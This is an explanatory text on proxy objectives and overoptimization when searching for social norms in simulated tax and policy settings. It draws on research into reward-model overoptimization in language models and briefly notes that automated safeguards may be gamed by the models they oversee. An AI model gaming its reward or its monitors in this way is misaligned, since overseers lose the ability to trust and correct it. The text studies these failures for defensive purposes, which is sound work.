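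The true bias is probably much smaller, partly because the candidates differ in quality. Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their simulations that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. The runs also vary less than this calculation assumes. Under the fairness norms, on average 96.5% of the ten evaders finish in the poorest fifth. If the evaders' fates are independent, the grade has a standard deviation of 2√(0.965 × 0.035 / 10) = 0.12. The standard error is then 0.005, and the bias is at most about 0.02.

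A bias of a few hundredths still matters when two norm systems have close scores. The maximin norms score 0.74 on their weaker value, and the product norms score 0.71 on theirs. At a fairness score of 0.74, the same calculation allows a bias of up to 0.04, so luck could explain the whole 0.03 difference if 0.74 is the winning score from the search itself.

To remove the bias, the designer runs the winning norms another 500 times with new random numbers and reports only the new average. The errors in the new runs did not affect which norms won, so they are as likely to lower the score as to raise it. New random numbers also help if the designer tested every candidate on the same 500 starting populations, because the search may have fitted the norms to quirks of those populations, such as evaders who happened to start poor.

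Rerunning the winner corrects its score but can't show whether a better candidate lost through bad luck. To check, the designer could rescore the best 20 candidates with 10,000 runs each, choose a new winner from those scores, and rerun it to get the published figure. The rescoring takes 200,000 runs, less than 1% of a full search.

If new runs are too expensive, Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate x towards the average candidate:

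adjusted score = m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average true score of the candidates, τ is the standard deviation of their true scores, and σ is the standard error. With m = 0.5, τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.045, a score of 0.74 falls only to 0.73. If σ is 0.2 instead, it falls to 0.62.

Integer programs have the same problem, because people's judgements contain errors. Suppose 50 norms all deserve a promotion degree of 0.5, and the reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the program selects the ten norms the reviewers rated highest, their ratings will average about 0.77. A simulator can't correct this, but a second panel can if it hasn't seen the first panel's numbers.

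### Bad proxies and omitted values

Two troubling results in the tax society have different causes, and new runs would not change either one. The norms optimized for equality let most evaders become the richest agents, and the norms optimized for fairness impoverish many agents who paid their taxes.

The equality result arises because the objective omitted fairness. The society is very nearly equal, so someone who cared only about equality would have little to complain about. The objection is that it is unfair for evaders to benefit from cheating and hold the top places.

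The fairness result comes from a bad proxy. Montes and Sierra's formula measures only how many evaders finish in the poorest fifth. Most people who care about fairness also think that honest taxpayers shouldn't suffer for what others did, so they could reject this outcome on grounds of fairness alone. If Montes and Sierra are instead read as defining fairness as punishing evaders, the formula is accurate and the welfare of honest taxpayers is an omitted value. But then "fairness" means much less than it does to the public whose values the norms are supposed to serve.

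The designer has to add an omitted value to the objective alongside the others, whereas a bad proxy needs a new formula. Here the designer needs to know how poor the honest agents in the poorest fifth are. Counting them wouldn't help, because there are at least 30 of them under any norms. A better formula might compare each evader with an honest agent who started with the same wealth, and separately penalise honest agents' losses.

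### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the value plus some noise, so a high score is partly noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
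- Extremal: the proxy tracks the value in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. Narrower gaps in wealth often go with better lives for the poor, but not if a village narrows them by burning coins.
- Causal: the proxy and the value go together, but changing one doesn't change the other. If careful people both file their tax returns early and pay in full, obliging everyone to file early may not reduce evasion.
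- Adversarial: people manipulate the measure, like the simulated doctors who exaggerated how ill their patients were.

Noise alone doesn't always make further optimization harmful. If the value and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the Bayesian formula above gives the expected value of a candidate with score x. The designer gets less than the score indicates, but the expected value always rises with x.

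This changes if very large errors are more common than very large true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure that equals the goal plus an error. When the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Suppose the true benefit of each candidate norm system is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The simulator scores most of them correctly, but a bug adds between 100 and 1,000 points to one in every thousand. The best-scoring of ten candidates has an average true benefit of about 9, because the bug rarely affects any of them. Among 10,000 candidates, the bug almost certainly affects several, and the winner is the one with the largest error. Its true benefit averages about 5, no better than a random choice. If the same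 norms always trigger the bug, rerunning the simulation gives the same inflated score.

Both calculations assume that a norm system's error doesn't depend on its true value. This is doubtful for norms. A 100% tax, for example, is likely to be a bad rule and also likely to take the simulator outside the conditions it was built for. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account without the independence assumption.

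### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an optimizer whose objective omits some things people care about. In one example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of these four attributes, but the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the other two are hard to measure. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100.

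Suppose revenue and quality each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. The optimizer then shifts attention from diversity and well-being to revenue and quality.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The optimizer raises utility at first, but utility peaks when the objective reaches 10 and ends below where it started. The objective rises throughout, so it does not show when utility has peaked.

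Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could reduce that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise its objective. They also show that, under two conditions, optimizing any objective that omits a particular attribute will eventually push utility below any given level, whatever algorithm is used. Roughly, raising one attribute must eventually lose more utility through the others than it gains, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

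These conditions suggest that omitting a value does no harm if the norms can't affect it, or if lowering it wouldn't raise the score. Limits on the norms also limit the damage. For example, Montes and Sierra's 50% cap on the chance of catching an evader could help protect privacy. Their formulas don't penalize surveillance, so without the cap a search would increase it as long as that raised the score. Selecting from a list of human-written norms may also be safer, because people can leave out the most extreme rules before the search begins.

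Including every value isn't enough if the objective trades them off wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider objectives that increase with everything people care about but may weigh those things differently than people do. They prove that such an objective can reduce human value to a given level if and only if some point on the Pareto front is that bad. In their example, a restaurant's software is rewarded for both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The result also applies to the tax solution that left the richest fifth with 99.9% of all wealth. If that solution really was on the front, some formula that rewards all five groups' values would pick it, or something very close to it.

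Testing a formula on typical outcomes may not reveal the problem. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, and so four possible settings:

| Setting | Human value | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The objective is exactly right for three of the four junction settings, but the optimizer chooses the one that causes a crash. Cross and colleagues show that an objective like this always exists in a world with continuously varying states, however small an error the designer tolerates. They stress that their proof doesn't establish how likely such objectives are. The ones in the proof are also unnatural, with a thin spike of high value at the worst state. Still, the junction example shows why a designer should ask people to judge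 the outcomes the search found, as well as a random sample.

### Overoptimization in trained models

Researchers have measured this effect in language models. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to know how far one can optimize against such a proxy before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people:

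1. The gold model compared pairs of answers and labelled the better one in each. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as proxies.
3. They optimized answers against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.
4. They scored the results with the gold model.

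The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For the method that keeps the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the entire gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

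Larger proxies and more training data reduced the overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues argue that ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, since it would only slow the improvement. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which the optimized answers become unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are usually better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

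More recent papers add reasons why better training may not solve this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that even perfect optimization would leave a gap between the stated objective and what the developers wanted, and that reward models often blend partly conflicting aims. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that automated safeguards may game their own objectives or be gamed by the models they oversee.

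All this evidence concerns trained AI models, not norms, so it does not justify applying Gao and colleagues' formula to a tax code. The closest parallel in norm design is Koster and colleagues' investment game. Its virtual players are also learned models of people, so a planner could in principle find rules that score well with the virtual players but not with real people.

### Rules that work only in the simulator

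In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because the patterns partly result from people's responses to the old one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose 1,000 taxpayers owe 100 coins each. The authority audits 100 of them at a cost of 20 coins each, and 5% evade. Leaving aside fines and recovered taxes, it keeps 95,000 − 2,000 = 93,000 coins. A model that treats the 5% evasion rate as fixed predicts that abolishing audits would raise this to 95,000. If 40% evade once the audits stop, the authority will collect 60,000.

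Lucas's critique led many economists to model people's goals and constraints, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed. Planners whose agents relearn their behaviour under each set of rules do something similar, which answers part of his critique. But the designer still fixes what the agents can do and what they want, including how guilty they feel about cheating, and a new policy may change these too.

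A simulator can also contain a mistake unrelated to behaviour. In the tax society, money grows only in the common fund, by 5% a step, so an optimizer maximizing total wealth would tax everyone at 100%. If nobody evades, this would make the society 63% richer after ten steps. New runs would confirm the score, and people might well like the simulated result. Discovering that the gain comes from an arbitrary assumption would require testing the policy in a different simulator or reading the code.

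A 2021 study of interpretable and robust policy design with the AI Economist tested learned policies against some simulator errors. It fitted a simulation to US data from the COVID-19 pandemic and trained policies for how strict each state's restrictions should be and how much the federal government should pay in subsidies. By its measure of health and economic outcomes, the learned policies did better than the real ones. The study also reports that the policies were robust when the simulation over- or underestimated infection rates.

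This is useful evidence that the results didn't depend on one exact estimate, but changing a number in a simulator doesn't test its other assumptions. The learning agents in this study represent governments, and the public's response comes from relationships fitted to past data. If people grow tired of restrictions, or respond differently to a policy they have never experienced, every version of the simulation could be wrong in the same way.

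### Testing rules on other models

A held-out simulator is one that the designer uses only to test the result of the search. It can detect simulator error but not proxy error, because it uses the same value function as the search. It also works only once or twice, because a designer who keeps adjusting the norms until they pass has made it part of the search.

In the earlier tax example, the two workers' incomes of 20 and 80 coins shrank by 1% for each percentage point of tax. Suppose the true figure could also be 0.5% or 1.5%. The table gives the score, total income multiplied by equality, under each assumption.

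| Tax | Incomes shrink by 0.5% per point | 1% per point | 1.5% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 16.7% | 45.8 | 41.7 | 37.5 |
| 24.4% | 48.0 | 41.3 | 34.6 |
| 66.7% | 53.3 | 26.7 | 0 |

A search that used only the 0.5% model would select a tax of 66.7%, with a predicted score of 53.3. Testing that tax on the 1% model would give half that score and expose the problem.

Worst-case optimization goes further by choosing the rule with the highest minimum score across all the models. Here it selects no tax, which guarantees a score of 40. This protects against every model on the list but gives up any improvement, and adding one very pessimistic model could rule out almost any policy in the same way. A less cautious method minimizes the largest regret, which is the gap between a rule's score and the best possible score under the same model. It selects a tax of 24.4%, which is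 never more than 5.4 points below the best. If the designer thinks the three models are equally likely, a tax of 16.7% gives the best average score.

None of these methods accounts for a response that every model leaves out. If no model includes emigration, a rule that drives workers abroad can pass every test.

### Limiting how far the search goes

A designer can also restrict how far new rules may depart from existing ones, for example by letting each tax rate move at most five percentage points. This guards against both proxy and simulator error, because people already know roughly how society works under rules close to the current ones. However, it protects bad rules as well as good ones, and a small change in a rule can still have a large effect. For example, cutting the chance of an audit from 2% to zero changes it by only two percentage points but removes the deterrent.

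Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that limiting the optimizer's effects would work better in theory. If the optimizer must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in the objective is a real gain. But designers usually omit values because they have overlooked them or can't measure them, so they can't easily check that those values haven't changed.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model did no better than early stopping, which ends the optimization sooner. The penalty didn't raise the gold score that the model could reach at a given distance from the original, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

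Stopping early helps when a proxy is good at first and gets worse, as in the recommendation example. It doesn't help with a causal failure, where raising the proxy never did any good. The designer also has to know when to stop. Montes and Sierra's search stops once a score passes 0.9, but that score is the proxy, so it can't show whether the search has passed the point where the norms were best. People would have to judge the highest-scoring candidate every few generations to find that out.

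A designer can also choose at random from the best-scoring candidates. Cross and colleagues suggest this for AI systems, under the name "quantilizer". In the example with 10,000 norm systems and a bug, the top 1% contains about 10 candidates that the bug affected and 90 very good ones. Picking one of these 100 at random gives an average true benefit of about 9.5, compared with about 5 for the highest scorer. Citizens may object to a law chosen by lottery, but the designer could instead give the 100 candidates to a legislature, which could also reject any that look absurd.

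### Revising the rules

The remaining remedy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse, is to put rules into force, see what happens and change the objective. In their model, people choose at each review the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and the optimizer works on those until the next review. They prove that utility rises at every step, provided that the optimizer doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often people review it. If the optimizer might waste resources, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

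Revision can address both proxy and simulator errors. A government that sees honest taxpayers becoming poor can add their welfare to the objective, and it can learn from data gathered under the new rules how people actually respond to them. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining a reward model k times during optimization should add an amount proportional to log k to the final gold score, if each round behaves like the first. They reason that retraining reduces the damage from extremal failures but not from ordinary noise.

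The assumption that change is slow seems reasonable for tax rates, which a legislature can review each year, but much less so for laws whose effects take decades to appear. Revision also can't undo some harms, such as a family losing its home in the first year of a bad law. People who benefit from the law may fight its repeal, which matters because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee depends on people keeping the power to change the objective.

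### Whether anyone has measured this for norms

To measure overoptimization in norm design, a researcher would have to record the score as the search progresses, along with an independent judgement of how well each set of norms serves the value. The result would be a curve like Gao and colleagues', and its peak would show where further optimization began to do harm. None of the norm-design studies by Montes and Sierra, Riad and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, Koster and colleagues or Wang and colleagues reports such a curve.

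Some of these studies compare a few points. When Wang and colleagues optimized hospital rules for profit alone, exaggerated billing increased. But profit wasn't meant as a proxy for honesty, so this is an example of an omitted value, not of a proxy failing. In the common-resource game, people earned more coins under the retrained planner than under the simple rule, but they preferred the simple rule. This is closer to an example of a proxy failing, but it compares two finished rules and doesn't show whether people's approval ever fell as training continued.

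The tax society would be an easy place to start, since Montes and Sierra have released their code. A researcher could save the best norms from every tenth generation, simulate each set again with new random numbers, and ask people which of the resulting societies they think is fairest.
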